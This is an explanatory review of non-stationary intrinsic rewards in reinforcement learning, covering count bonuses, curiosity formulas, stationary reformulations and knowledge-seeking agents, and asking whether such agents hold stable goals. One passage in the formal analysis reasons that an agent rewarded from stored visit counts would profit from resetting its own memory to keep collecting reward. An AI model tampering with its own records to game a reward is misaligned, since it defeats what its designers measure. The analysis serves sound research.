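# Non-stationary intrinsic rewards and whether they yield stable goals

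## What intrinsic rewards are and what would count as a stable goal

An intrinsic reward is a score that a learning agent computes for itself, without any signal about an assigned task. Engineers use such rewards to make software agents and robots explore when a task offers little feedback or when there is no task, and psychologists use closely related ideas to explain curiosity and play. Most intrinsic rewards depend on what the agent already knows. For example, an event may score highly because the agent failed to predict it, and the score drops once the agent can predict it. Such a reward is non-stationary, meaning that it changes over time for the same action in the same situation. Ordinary goals last for a while, so someone who wants to build a boat still wants to after fitting the first plank. It is unclear whether an agent with a non-stationary reward can have goals of that kind, and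 the answer depends partly on what exactly has to stay the same.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical scores called rewards. For example, the agent might be a small robot in a playroom with a ball, a light switch and some boxes. At each moment, the room is in some state (where the ball is, whether the light is on), the robot takes an action (roll forward, kick, press), and the robot receives a reward. The robot's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. The robot learns by changing its policy to get more reward.

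What counts is reward over the long run. A robot that cared only about the next second would never cross the room to reach the switch. The usual measure is the discounted return:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the present step, r₁ is the reward at the next, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as the same reward now. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) states the agent's aim as finding the policy with the highest expected return. Many algorithms do this by learning values, which estimate the return that will follow a state or an action, and then choosing actions with high values. Because these estimates are built from past rewards, they can be out of date.

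Barto (2012) argues in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* that reward can come from inside an animal or robot. Readers easily miss this because standard diagrams put the critic, the source of the reward, in the agent's environment. But the theory's "agent" corresponds only to the part of the animal or robot that learns from reward. The critic is elsewhere in the same creature, and in an animal it is in the nervous system. The learning algorithm works the same way whether the reward comes from a trainer's button or from a calculation inside the robot.

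### Extrinsic and intrinsic reward

An extrinsic reward, or task reward, comes from outside the agent and marks a specified result. For example, the robot's owner might award one point each time the ball lands in a box, whether it is the first success or the hundredth. The survey *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* accordingly treats extrinsic reward as a static function of the environment. An intrinsic reward needs neither an outside source nor a specified result. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, requires only that the agent compute it from what it observes during its lifetime, without access to hidden facts about the environment.

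Psychologists draw the line somewhat differently, calling an activity intrinsically motivated when a person does it for its own sake. In *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, Oudeyer and Kaplan warn against confusing this with motivation that arises inside the person. In their example, a child who does his mathematics homework to avoid punishment by his parents has an external, extrinsic motive. If he does it because he dreams of a certain job, his motive is internal but still extrinsic, since the homework serves a separate end. He is intrinsically motivated only if he does it because he enjoys the mathematics. On their definition, searching for surprising situations, whatever they contain, is intrinsically motivated, while searching for food is not, even though hunger arises in the body.

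An agent can learn from both kinds of reward at once. A common method, which Yu and colleagues also give, is a weighted sum, r = λr_int + (1 − λ)r_ext, where λ is the weight on the intrinsic reward and lies between 0 and 1.

### Four rewards that depend on knowledge

An agent's knowledge state is everything it has learned so far: its record of visits, its beliefs, and its world model, which predicts what will happen next. A knowledge-dependent drive is a fixed rule that computes reward from both the world and this knowledge state. Four such drives recur in the literature.

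The count bonus is the simplest. It shrinks each time the agent returns to a place or sees the same thing again. In the version that Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, analyse, an observation that the agent has already made N times earns

r = 1/√(N + 1).

A diner who chooses restaurants this way gets a reward of 1 from the first visit, 0.5 from the fourth and 0.1 from the hundredth, regardless of the food's quality. In a rich environment the exact scene almost never recurs, so the method Viteri and colleagues take up infers an effective count from how much a predictor's probability for a scene rises after one more observation of it.

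A prediction-error reward measures how wrong the world model was. If the agent predicted ê and then observed e, it receives

r = C·‖ê − e‖,

the distance between the two, times a constant C. Someone who lifts a milk carton she believes to be full, and finds it nearly empty, has just made an error of perhaps 800 grams. On the second lift the error is gone. When the model gives probabilities instead of a single guess, a common substitute is surprisal, −log₂ q, where q is the probability that the model had assigned to what then happened. An event with probability one half has a surprisal of one bit.

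An agent rewarded for surprisal can keep earning reward after it has stopped learning. A fair coin, for example, yields one bit of surprisal on every toss forever, even when there is nothing more to learn about the coin. Researchers call this the noisy TV problem, after an agent that sits in front of a screen of static. Viteri and colleagues prove an exact version of it. At startup, their agent makes an irrevocable choice between finding out whether an alarm will ever ring and keeping a random display running whose workings it already knows. Every policy that maximises discounted surprisal picks the display, whatever the discount factor.

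Information gain avoids the coin's trap by measuring the change in the agent's beliefs. If q(Q) is the probability of hypothesis Q before an observation and p(Q) the probability after it, then

r = Σ p(Q) log₂ [p(Q)/q(Q)],

with the sum running over all hypotheses. Suppose your keys are in one of four drawers, each equally likely. Opening the right drawer at the first try yields two bits. Opening an empty one yields about 0.4 bits, because three candidates remain. Opening the same drawer again yields nothing, and so does tossing a coin that you know to be fair. The drawback is practical: the agent must keep probabilities over everything that might be true, and Oudeyer and Kaplan note that this is not always tractable when the possibilities are continuous.

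Learning progress needs only a predictor that improves. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) writes it as

r = log p_new(s) − log p_old(s),

where s is what the agent has just observed, p_old the model before learning from it and p_new the model afterwards. A baker with a new oven gives one chance in eight to a loaf being done at forty minutes. It is done at forty minutes, and next time she gives that outcome one chance in two; with logarithms to base 2, her progress is two bits. Once she knows the oven her estimates stop moving and the reward is zero. A second version compares average errors over stretches of time, which works for skills as well as predictions, but the comparison has to stay within one kind of situation. Oudeyer and Kaplan give the case of a robot that watches a leaf in the wind and then turns to a white wall. Its errors plunge, and a careless formula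 would reward it for learning when it has learned nothing.

All four rewards fall towards zero for a ball whose behaviour the robot can learn completely, but they differ for things it cannot learn.

### Where the idea came from

In the early 1950s, psychologists tried to explain exploration as a bodily drive like hunger. Robert White objected in 1959 that exploring does not restore a disturbed balance in the body as eating does. He proposed that people and animals want to deal effectively with their surroundings, a motive he named effectance. In the 1960s, Daniel Berlyne traced curiosity to properties such as novelty, surprise and complexity. He called them collative because they depend on comparison. Something is novel, for example, only in relation to what someone has met before. Berlyne also observed that moderately novel situations attracted people most. The four formulas above derive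 from Berlyne's approach, while rewards for skill or for control over events derive from White's.

Jürgen Schmidhuber gave these ideas an early computational form. In 1990 he designed a system that rewarded a controller for mismatches between its world model and reality. As the model learns, the mismatches shrink, so the controller receives less reward for the actions that produced them, abandons those actions, and turns to whatever is still unpredictable. Schmidhuber described the controller as getting "bored" and wanted this effect, since training on well-understood parts of the world wastes time. To keep the controller from fixating on noise, *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) rewards expected improvement of the model instead of error. He tested the new system in an artificial world of 100 states that reacted partly at random and partly by fixed rules. The model's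 error on the rule-governed reactions fell up to ten times faster than under random exploration.

So the reward was designed from the beginning to fade. By the standards of 1991, an agent that stayed with the ball after mastering it would have been malfunctioning.

Oudeyer and Kaplan (2007), in *What is intrinsic motivation?*, sorted computational proposals for intrinsic rewards into a formal typology. Knowledge-based rewards depend on how the agent's predictions compare with events, and competence-based rewards depend on how its achievements compare with the goals it has set itself. A smaller class, morphological rewards, depends only on patterns in the present sensory input, such as several sensors changing in step. Rewards of the first two kinds typically shift as the agent learns, whereas morphological rewards typically stay the same, so an intrinsic reward need not be non-stationary.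 More recently, *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) compares 24 intrinsic objectives in a single framework, grouped under curiosity, entropy (broad coverage of possible states) and competency.

### The rule, the target and what the agent has learned

Suppose the robot's reward is surprise, computed as r = 1 − P, where P is the probability its world model assigned to what happened. When the robot first kicks the ball, the model gives the ball's actual path a probability of 0.1, so the reward is 0.9. After two hundred kicks, the model predicts the path correctly nearly every time, P is 0.99, and the reward for a kick is only 0.01. The light switch, which the robot has hardly touched, now gives a larger reward, so the robot rolls away from the ball.

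The rule, r = 1 − P, has not changed since the first kick. We can even describe the robot's reward function as fixed if we count its knowledge as part of the state (theorists call this an augmented state).

The target of a drive is the object, place or activity that it rewards most at a given moment. Here the target has changed from the ball to the switch. The direction of such a change depends on the reward rule. Oudeyer and Kaplan also describe a familiarity reward, r = C divided by the prediction error, under which the ball would earn more reward with every kick and the robot would grow more attached to it. A target can move whenever the reward depends on what the agent knows, but it moves away from what the agent has mastered only if the reward favors the unknown.

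Whether the robot keeps what it has learned is a separate question, and the answer depends on how the robot is built. In a system like Schmidhuber's, a single controller handles all behavior, so the tendency to kick weakens when kicking stops earning reward. The world model may still predict the ball's motion correctly after the robot has stopped doing anything with the ball.

Singh, Barto and Chentanez, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, built an agent that kept its skills after the intrinsic reward that prompted them had faded. Its simulated playroom held a ball, a bell, a light switch, two blocks that turned music on and off, and a toy monkey that cried out only in the dark, with the music playing and the bell ringing. The agent earned intrinsic reward for changes in light and sound, in proportion to how badly it had predicted them. It switched the light on and off many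 times, the reward dwindled, and it moved on to harder things. But it had also stored a separate skill for each kind of event, with its own action values, and the fading reward could not erode those values because intrinsic reward never entered them. The agent kept using the light switch long after the light had stopped being rewarding, because the switch was part of the fourteen-action sequence that made the monkey cry out. The world was small, and its designers had decided which events mattered and that the agent would store skills, so the result shows that a skill can outlast its reward, but not how often this happens in agents without such a store.

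Knowledge can last even when a policy does not. Keller and colleagues let agents explore under each of their 24 objectives, then used the world models the agents had built to train new policies for tasks that had not guided the exploration. On 25 simulated body-control tasks, where sensors reported joint positions directly, many of these policies matched agents trained on the task itself. In Craftax, a survival game that the agent sees as images, the best policy reached 51% of the performance of agents trained on the task itself. In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) argue that an agent built on a language model counts as curious only if what it learns from an investigation remains available after the text of that investigation has left its working context. Their definition does not require the agent to stay interested in the same thing.

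Which of these must last before it makes sense to say that the robot has a goal?

If the reward rule counts as the goal, then every agent with unchanging reward code has a stable goal, even one that never touches the same object twice. An observer can't use that stability to predict whether the robot will be near the ball tomorrow. The case for this view is that we describe people's goals in a similar way. A stamp collector loses interest in each stamp once it is in the album, but we would say he has one goal, to complete the collection, rather than a thousand short-lived ones. On this view, the robot has likewise pursued surprise all along.

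In ordinary usage, having a stable goal tends to mean sticking with the same target. The boat builder has a goal because she keeps returning to the same boat when the work is no longer new and other things compete for her attention. Goal persistence, in this sense, is continued pursuit of one target through learning, distraction and the loss of novelty. But a robot that keeps watching a screen of static also stays with one target, and few people would say this gives it a purpose. Whether a goal counts as persistent also depends on how broadly one describes the target. Interest in "the ball" lasted an afternoon, while interest in "things in this room that make a noise" may last for months.

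Learned behaviour is the weakest candidate for a stable goal if it means skill alone, since a person can know how to swim and never want to. Learned values are more promising because they guide choices. The robot's high value for kicking will keep it returning to the ball for some time after the reward has gone, but further kicks will correct its forecast of reward, and it will stop. To keep returning after that, the robot would need a commitment, meaning a mechanism that keeps a chosen goal in force after its initial attraction has faded.

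An experimenter could tell these cases apart by removing the ball for a week and then returning it. If only the rule has lasted, and the robot has forgotten nothing, it will ignore the ball. If the skill has lasted too, the robot will still ignore the ball but will kick it well when a task requires it. A robot with a persistent goal would go to the ball unprompted, even though it could already predict exactly how the ball would roll, much as people keep playing football for decades.

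## Formal analysis: whether a changing reward means a changing goal

Theorists usually model reinforcement learning as a Markov decision process, in which the expected reward and the probability of each next state depend only on the present state and the agent's action. This dependence stays the same while the agent learns. Every finite Markov decision process has an optimal policy that depends only on the present state, and the classic convergence proofs show that certain algorithms will find it if they keep trying every action in every state. A count bonus shrinks each time the agent repeats an action in the same place, so whether it fits the model depends on what the state includes.

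### Two rooms

Suppose an agent stands in a hallway with one room on the left and one on the right. On each turn, it enters a room, collects a bonus and returns to the hallway. The bonus is 1/√N, where N is the number of visits to that room, including the current one. The agent earns a bonus of 1 on its first visit to the left room, 0.71 on its second and 0.58 on its third, although nothing in the room has changed.

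After one visit to the left room, the right room pays more. After a visit to the right room as well, the two are level again. If the agent goes left whenever they are level, the room it should choose switches after every visit:

| Visits so far (left, right) | Bonus for going left | Bonus for going right | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | left (tie) |
| 1, 0 | 0.71 | 1.00 | right |
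| 1, 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | left (tie) |
| 2, 1 | 0.58 | 0.71 | right |

An agent that observes only the hallway sees the same thing before each choice, so its policy is a single number, the probability of going left. Always going left earns a total reward of 2.78 over four visits. The best such policy goes left half the time and earns 3.27 on average. Alternating would earn 3.41, but a fixed probability can't guarantee that the agent alternates.

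If the state includes the visit counts, then being in the hallway after one visit to the left room and none to the right is a different state from being there after two visits to the left and one to the right. The bonuses available in each state never change. The agent can follow the same policy in all of these states, going to the less visited room, or to the left room if the counts are equal.

This policy is optimal for every discount factor. Each room's bonus falls with every visit, from 1 to 0.71 to 0.58 and so on. If the agent always takes the larger bonus available, its total after any number of turns is the highest possible for that many turns, so no other policy ever gets ahead. With the bonus alone, the alternation continues forever, but a task reward in one of the rooms would eventually disrupt it.

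### The hidden part of the state

*Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives* (Creus Castanyer, Romoff and Berseth, 2023) treats non-stationary bonuses as a case of partial observability, meaning that the agent does not see everything that determines its reward. Its example is a reward that follows one rule on odd time steps and another on even ones. An agent that cannot tell odd steps from even ones cannot account for the changes in reward or follow the best policy, which switches at every step. Adding one bit of input that marks the step as odd or even makes the problem an ordinary Markov decision process again. For a count bonus, the missing information is the table of counts, and for a prediction-error reward, it is the weights of the prediction network, which change as the network trains.

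The convergence guarantees then fail for two reasons. The best policy may be outside the set the algorithm searches, as alternation was for the agent that saw only the hallway. The agent's value estimates also go out of date as it forms them. After one visit to the left room, it has seen a bonus of 1, but the next visit gives 0.71. *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL* (2020) adds that learning values from a changing bonus takes more data, and that the estimates still include the bonus for reaching a new area after the area is no longer new.

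In *The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration*, Mutti, De Santi and Restelli (2022) prove that forgetting is a general disadvantage for agents that aim to cover their environment evenly. In their illustration, an agent starts between two rooms with just enough steps to tour both. A policy without memory has to choose a room at random each time the agent is back in the middle. Its coverage is even when averaged over many runs, but in half of them it tours one room twice and never sees the other. An agent that remembers where it has been tours both rooms every time. Mutti and colleagues show that some deterministic policy with access to the full history always achieves the best expected coverage in a single run, whereas a memoryless policy falls short wherever it would have to randomise.

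An agent can still learn without the guarantees. In *An Intrinsic Reward Mechanism for Efficient Exploration*, Şimşek and Barto (2006) wanted an agent to practise in whatever way would leave it with the best policy for a later task, so they rewarded it for improvements in its value estimates. In their formal model, a state has an external part, such as the agent's location, and an internal part, which holds its value estimates and other data. The two parts together satisfy the Markov property, but the combined set of states was far too large to learn over, so they had the agent use only the external part. They argued that the agent could still track the changing reward, because a single experience changes the estimates only slightly and the reward therefore drifts slowly. Over 30 trials in a maze with rewards of different sizes, their agent learned better policies than agents that explored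 at random or picked the least-tried action. The hallway is a harder case for this approach because the better room can change on every turn.

### Putting the knowledge into the state

Creus Castanyer and colleagues took the other course and showed the agent what it had been missing. Their framework, SOFE (Stationary Objectives for Exploration), starts by writing the bonus as

B(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁ | φₜ).

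Here sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at time t, sₜ₊₁ is the next state, and φₜ denotes the bonus parameters, meaning everything else the bonus depends on. If φₜ changes over time, the bonus is non-stationary.

The designer next finds sufficient statistics for φₜ, a set of numbers that contains everything about the past needed to compute the bonus. For a count bonus, these are the visit counts. For a bonus of −log p(s), where p is a bell curve fitted to the states visited so far, they are the curve's mean and variance. For E3B, which works with images, the statistic is a matrix C. A neural network turns each image into a list of numbers ψ, and C summarises the lists from earlier in the episode. The bonus is ψᵀC⁻¹ψ, which is large when an image is unlike the earlier ones.

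The designer then gives the policy these numbers along with its ordinary observation, and together they form the augmented state. The bonus formula does not change, and an ordinary learning algorithm trains the policy. Because the rewards and the environment's dynamics are the same in both versions of the problem, a policy that is optimal in the augmented version is also optimal in the original.

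The cleanest tests used 32 by 32 mazes with no goal. All agents received the same count bonus, but only some saw the counts, so only seeing the counts could explain a difference between the groups. Agents that saw the counts generally covered more of the maze. The same was true in a three-dimensional landscape with lava, water and jump pads. There, Creus Castanyer and colleagues counted visits on a 24 by 24 grid and averaged the results over six training runs.

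One maze also had a goal that an agent could reach only through 75 coordinated actions. Agents without a bonus never reached it. Three of the learning algorithms came close to the best possible score, but only when the agent saw the counts. One of the three used a network with memory, which could in principle have learned to keep count by itself, but explicit counts still helped it.

In DeepSea, a standard test of exploration, the agent starts in the top left corner of a grid and drops one row per step, moving left or right as it goes. The prize of 1 is in the bottom right corner, so the agent has to go right every time, at a small cost per move. Creus Castanyer and colleagues compared SOFE with DeRL, an earlier method that trains one policy to explore and a separate one to earn the task reward. The average scores over 100,000 evaluation episodes, with one standard deviation, were as follows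 when both methods used the value-learning algorithm DQN:

| Grid size | DeRL | SOFE |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.98 ± 0.09 | 0.97 ± 0.29 |
| 14 | 0.95 ± 0.17 | 0.78 ± 0.21 |
| 20 | 0.40 ± 0.08 | 0.70 ± 0.28 |
| 24 | 0.53 ± 0.27 | 0.65 ± 0.26 |
| 30 | 0.10 ± 0.10 | 0.42 ± 0.33 |

SOFE did better on the large grids, but only with DQN, and its results varied widely. With the two other algorithms the team tried, it scored no more than 0.13 on grids of size 20 or larger. The two methods also differ in more than the agent's input, so the mazes are better evidence that hidden counts were the obstacle.

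With E3B, where the statistic is a 512-by-512 matrix, agents had to navigate mazes whose layout and appearance changed in every episode. They reached the goal consistently only when they received the matrix or its diagonal as input.

### What a large network would require

The augmented problem is a Markov decision process only if the knowledge update is Markovian, meaning that the next set of statistics depends only on the present set and the latest step. Visit counts meet this condition because each update adds one to the count for the state just visited and leaves the others unchanged.

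When a reward depends on a running average, it is easy to leave the number of observations out of the policy's input. The policy needs that number because one new observation shifts an average of three observations much further than an average of three hundred. *SMiRL* (Berseth, Geng and colleagues, 2019) rewards an agent more for familiar states than for surprising ones, using a curve fitted to the states of the current episode, and gives the policy both the curve's parameters and the number of states seen so far. For the bell-curve bonus, Creus Castanyer and colleagues give the policy only the mean and standard deviation, which are enough to compute the present bonus but not to predict how the next observation will change it.

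Neural networks are harder to fit into the scheme. For images, Berseth and colleagues added a network that compresses each picture, trained it across episodes, and did not include its weights in the policy's input. They acknowledge that this made the objective "somewhat non-stationary" and could hinder convergence, but performance improved significantly. For E3B, Creus Castanyer and colleagues treat the matrix C as the only part of the bonus that changes, but the formula also contains the network that produces ψ. If that network is still training, its weights change too, and the policy does not receive them as input.

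Suppose the bonus comes from a large predictive network that trains throughout the agent's life. Its next weights depend on its present weights, the latest batch of data, and usually running averages kept during training. If the batch comes from a store of old experience, the next weights also depend on the contents of the store. Putting all of this into the state would satisfy the condition exactly, even if batches are chosen at random, because a Markov decision process allows for randomness. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, go further and use the agent's entire history, which contains all the information a learning algorithm could have used. So a stationary description always exists, but no one can expect a policy to make good use of it when the network has millions of weights.

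The number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of steps. Three states and nine steps already give 3⁹, or 19,683. Mutti and colleagues prove that finding the best history-based policy for even coverage is NP-hard, so no efficient general method exists unless P = NP. Prajapat, Mutný and colleagues (2023), in *Submodular Reinforcement Learning*, study rewards that diminish when the agent has already visited similar states, and find that even a good approximation to the best policy is hard to compute in general. The two-room example was easy only because taking the larger bonus each time happened to be optimal.

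With lifelong counts, the total number of visits rises by one each turn, so an augmented state such as "hallway, two left, one right" can occur at most once in the agent's life, and convergence proofs that need every state to recur do not apply. They apply again if the counts reset to zero at the start of each episode. Otherwise the agent has to generalise from augmented states it has met to new ones. Creus Castanyer and colleagues hypothesise that neural networks are better at this than at learning from a changing reward. Their results support the hypothesis for tables of counts and for E3B's matrix, but they did not test it with the full weights of a predictive network.

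### An objective about the agent's own record

With the counts in the state, the hallway agent has one objective that never changes. If it ends with a visits to the left room and b to the right, its total bonus is

(1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√a) + (1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√b).

The total doesn't depend on the order of the visits or on any feature of the rooms. For a given number of visits, only a more even split between a and b raises it.

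Other drives lead to other objectives of this kind. In Şimşek and Barto's model, the ideal reward at each step is the increase in the value of the agent's task policy. Without discounting, these increases add up to the value of the last policy minus the value of the first. The reward varies from step to step, but the sum always measures how much the agent has improved at the task.

Creus Castanyer and colleagues showed how far such an agent's behaviour depends on its record. They took agents trained to explore without any task reward and gave them a false table of counts, in which every location but one already had visits. The agents headed efficiently for the remaining location, "self-identifying these as goals" in the paper's words, although nothing about the location had changed except its entry in the table.

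The objective can reasonably be called a goal in the full sense. An agent with a fixed goal often goes to different places as it learns. Lidayan and colleagues describe a caterpillar that hatches on a weed, where it can eat safely. One time in ten, a nearby bush has better food, but going there uses energy. If the caterpillar gives enough weight to the future, it should go and look, stay if the bush has the better food, and otherwise return to the weed for good. We would not say that its goal changed when it turned back. It is also normal for a goal to concern one's own knowledge, as when a student sets out to read all of Shakespeare's plays.

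A changing bonus may not even alter what the agent should do. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) proves this for an idealised dictation task in which observations arrive on a fixed schedule. The agent can affect only how far it gets through the sequence, and getting further never reduces its total bonus. One can therefore add any non-negative bonus based on the observations so far, with any weight, and the optimal policies remain exactly the same. (If the task reward comes only at the end, the result also requires a discount factor close enough to 1.)

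The fixed objective also helps predict what the agent will do. Suppose a third room opens after the agent has visited each of the two rooms a hundred times. The reward for the next visit to an old room would be just under 0.1, and the reward for each of the first hundred visits to the new room would be higher. An observer who knows the rule can predict that the agent will go to the new room a hundred times in a row.

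One objection is that the same construction works for any reward. Suppose a lottery held in advance picks an agent's favourite object for each of the next thousand days. If the state includes the date and the list of winners, this agent's reward is stationary too. So if a stationary reward in some augmented state were enough for a stable goal, every agent would have one, and the claim would tell us nothing. A defender can answer that the count rule fits on one line and applies to buildings the agent has never entered, whereas the lottery list is as long as the behaviour it describes. That seems right, and it is a reason to take the count rule seriously as an explanation of what the agent does, but it doesn't make either room matter to the agent. A boat builder whose half-finished boat burns has lost what she was working on, whereas the hallway agent is better off if the left room burns down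 and a new one opens, because the new room starts again at 1.

The caterpillar differs from the hallway agent in the same way. Its objective concerns food, and information is useful to it only for getting more food, whereas the hallway agent's whole objective is the record.

An agent can have an accurate record and still lack knowledge of the world. Viteri and colleagues also analysed a count bonus for their agent that must choose between inspecting an alarm and keeping a random display running. Over any horizon of 64 steps or more, every policy that maximises the summed bonus skips the inspection, because the display keeps producing varied labels while the inspected machine shows almost nothing but zeros. This preference depends on how the bonuses are combined. Over an unlimited future without discounting, every policy has an infinite total and a long-run average of zero, so all policies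 tie on either measure. A fixed reward rule does not specify how to combine the rewards, so it does not determine an objective until someone chooses a method.

The mathematics also leaves open whether N is the number of times the agent has actually been in the room or the number stored in its memory. The two are equal as long as nobody interferes with the memory. Suppose the hallway has a button that resets the stored counts to zero, takes one turn to press and gives no reward. If the bonus depends on the stored number, a patient agent should visit each room twice, press the button and start again. This yields 3.41 every five turns, or 0.68 per turn, forever, while without the button the bonus sinks towards zero. If the bonus depends on actual visits, pressing the button only wastes a turn and makes the agent forget where it has been.

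Engineers already guard against the milder forms of this. *Joint Agent Memory and Exploration Learning via Novelty Signals* (2026) trains agents to explore software through its graphical interface and rewards each step that runs new parts of the program's code. The record of which code has run persists when the browser returns to the start page. The paper requires that a state never register as new twice, because an agent could otherwise collect reward by cycling through a few states.

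A safeguard of this kind keeps the stored record accurate, so the two readings of N still recommend the same behaviour. They recommend different behaviour only for an agent that can access its own memory. Viteri and colleagues caution that their results describe the best policies for an objective, not how a learning algorithm performs in training, and the same caution applies to the button. An experimenter would have to install the button and observe a particular trained agent to find out which reading describes it.

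## Formal analysis: what the agent pursues in the long run, with and without a task reward

Someone who knows an agent's reward rule and history can predict its next move, but its long-run behavior depends on how the rewards add up. An agent can gain only so much information about a given question, so the total reward for learning about it is bounded. A count bonus shrinks with every visit, but its total grows without limit. Prediction error from a noisy source never falls to zero. These differences determine what the agent pursues in the long run and whether a small task reward can eventually outweigh the intrinsic reward.

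### A limited supply of information

Suppose a key is in one of eight boxes, and the agent considers each box equally likely. Information theorists measure such uncertainty by its entropy,

H = −Σ w log₂ w,

where w is the probability of a hypothesis and the sum runs over all hypotheses. For eight equal probabilities, H is 3 bits. An agent with a scanner that reports which half of the remaining boxes holds the key gains one bit from each of three scans. An agent that has to open the boxes one by one gains 0.19 bits from an empty first box and a little more from each empty box after that. On either route the total is exactly 3 bits, and from then on nothing about the key pays.

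When the probabilities are unequal, the entropy limits only the average total. A scientist who gives a theory one chance in 1,024 and then learns that it is true gains ten bits, although her expected gain beforehand was about 0.011 bits.

The general proof is short. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, defines information gain as the entropy of the agent's beliefs before an observation minus the entropy afterwards. Over a lifetime, the intermediate terms cancel:

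(H₀ − H₁) + (H₁ − H₂) + … + (H_{T−1} − H_T) = H₀ − H_T.

Entropy is never negative, so the total is at most H₀, the entropy of the agent's initial beliefs (its prior). Unlike the formula given earlier, this version of information gain can be negative on a single step. If evidence moves an agent from 90% confidence to 50%, its entropy rises by 0.53 bits, while the earlier formula gives a gain of 0.74 bits. The two versions are equal when averaged over what the agent expects to observe, so H₀ also limits the expected total under the earlier formula.

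### Knowledge-seeking agents

Orseau (2011), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, designed an ideal agent whose only aim is to explore its world completely. He placed it halfway between two older ideals, Solomonoff induction and AIXI. Solomonoff induction predicts by considering every computer program that could have produced the data so far, giving more weight to shorter programs. Marcus Hutter's AIXI uses predictions of this kind to plan for reward. Orseau's agent also predicts and plans, but it needs no teacher to provide rewards.

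Each hypothesis ν (nu) is a complete environment, a program that determines what the agent will observe after each action. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, give it a prior weight of 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for that environment. A world that takes 10 bits to describe starts with a weight of 1/1,024, and a world that takes 20 bits starts with about one millionth. The agent predicts an observation e by averaging over all the environments:

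ξ(e) = Σ w_ν ν(e).

Here ν(e) is the probability of e in environment ν, and w_ν is the agent's current confidence in ν. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017) point out in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* that the agent may be unsure of e because it does not know which environment it is in or because the environment involves chance.

The 2011 agent ignores this distinction and seeks observations that it considers improbable. In one version, the entropy-seeking agent, the reward is the surprisal −log₂ ξ(e). This works in a deterministic world, because an observation is improbable there only if some hypotheses predict something else, and making the observation rules those hypotheses out. Orseau proved that, for deterministic worlds and a certain class of planning horizons, the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, meaning that the value of its policy converges to the highest value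 any policy could achieve.

The design fails when the environment contains randomness, because a fair coin keeps yielding one bit of surprisal per toss, as in the noisy TV problem. In the interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (Muehlhauser, 2013), Orseau conceded that his first agent could get "addicted" to noise and stare at a detuned television forever.

Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, repaired this with an agent that maximises expected information gain. Leike gives its value as

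V = Σ w_ν KL(ν, ξ),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the predictions of environment ν depart from the agent's averaged predictions. A toss pays only to the extent that the hypotheses disagree about it.

Suppose the agent knows that a coin is either fair or two-headed and considers the two equally likely. The table gives the expected reward for the next toss, in bits:

| Tosses so far | Probability that the coin is two-headed | Entropy-seeking agent | Information-seeking agent |
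|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.31 |
| 1 head | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.32 |
| 2 heads | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| 3 heads | 0.89 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| 10 heads | 0.999 | 0.006 | 0.005 |
| any tail | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

Once a tail appears, the coin must be fair. The information-seeking agent then learns nothing more from tossing it, while the entropy-seeking agent will toss it forever. The table also shows that the total reward can be limited even if the reward doesn't fall at every step. After one head, the next toss is worth slightly more than the first, but the expected total is still at most one bit, the entropy of two equally likely hypotheses.

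Orseau and his co-authors proved that the 2013 agent learns to predict the consequences even of actions it does not take. Leike explains that this is unusual because a Bayesian agent that seeks task reward learns the true value of the policy it follows, but may never try another policy that it wrongly believes is worse. The information-seeking agent has no reason to settle for a familiar policy, because its whole objective is to explore. It also avoids inescapable traps, such as a pit in which every observation is identical, because it would have nothing left to learn there, even though it could predict everything perfectly.

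Orseau told Muehlhauser that the newer agent was "not a monomaniac agent" because it would probably not stay with one source of information for too long, and might leave to explore elsewhere and come back later. He offered this as an impression, not a theorem. If he is right, the agent's objective stays fixed while what it pursues changes, as with the hallway agent and its visit counts. But when the supply of information is finite, the agent can also run out of things to pursue. In the eight-box world, every policy has a value of zero once the agent has found the key, so all actions are equally good under its objective.

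These results concern ideal agents, which Aslanides and his co-authors stress are models of rational behaviour, not practical algorithms. The theorems also assume that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. If an information-seeking agent considered only deterministic programs, it would treat a fair coin as a hidden, fixed sequence of heads and tails. Each toss would seem to reveal the next entry, and because there are infinitely many programs to rule out, the agent could go on "learning" the sequence forever. Information gain therefore protects an agent from being distracted by noise only if its hypotheses allow for randomness.

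### When the prior has infinite entropy

With infinitely many hypotheses, the entropy of the prior can be infinite even though the probabilities add up to one. Suppose there is a one-half chance that the answer is among 4 equally likely candidates, a one-quarter chance that it is among 16 others, a one-eighth chance that it is among 256 others, and so on, squaring the number of candidates each time. Identifying the answer within a group takes 2 bits for the first group, 4 for the second, 8 for the third, and so on. For each group, the number of bits times the group's probability is exactly one, so the expected total over infinitely many groups is infinite.

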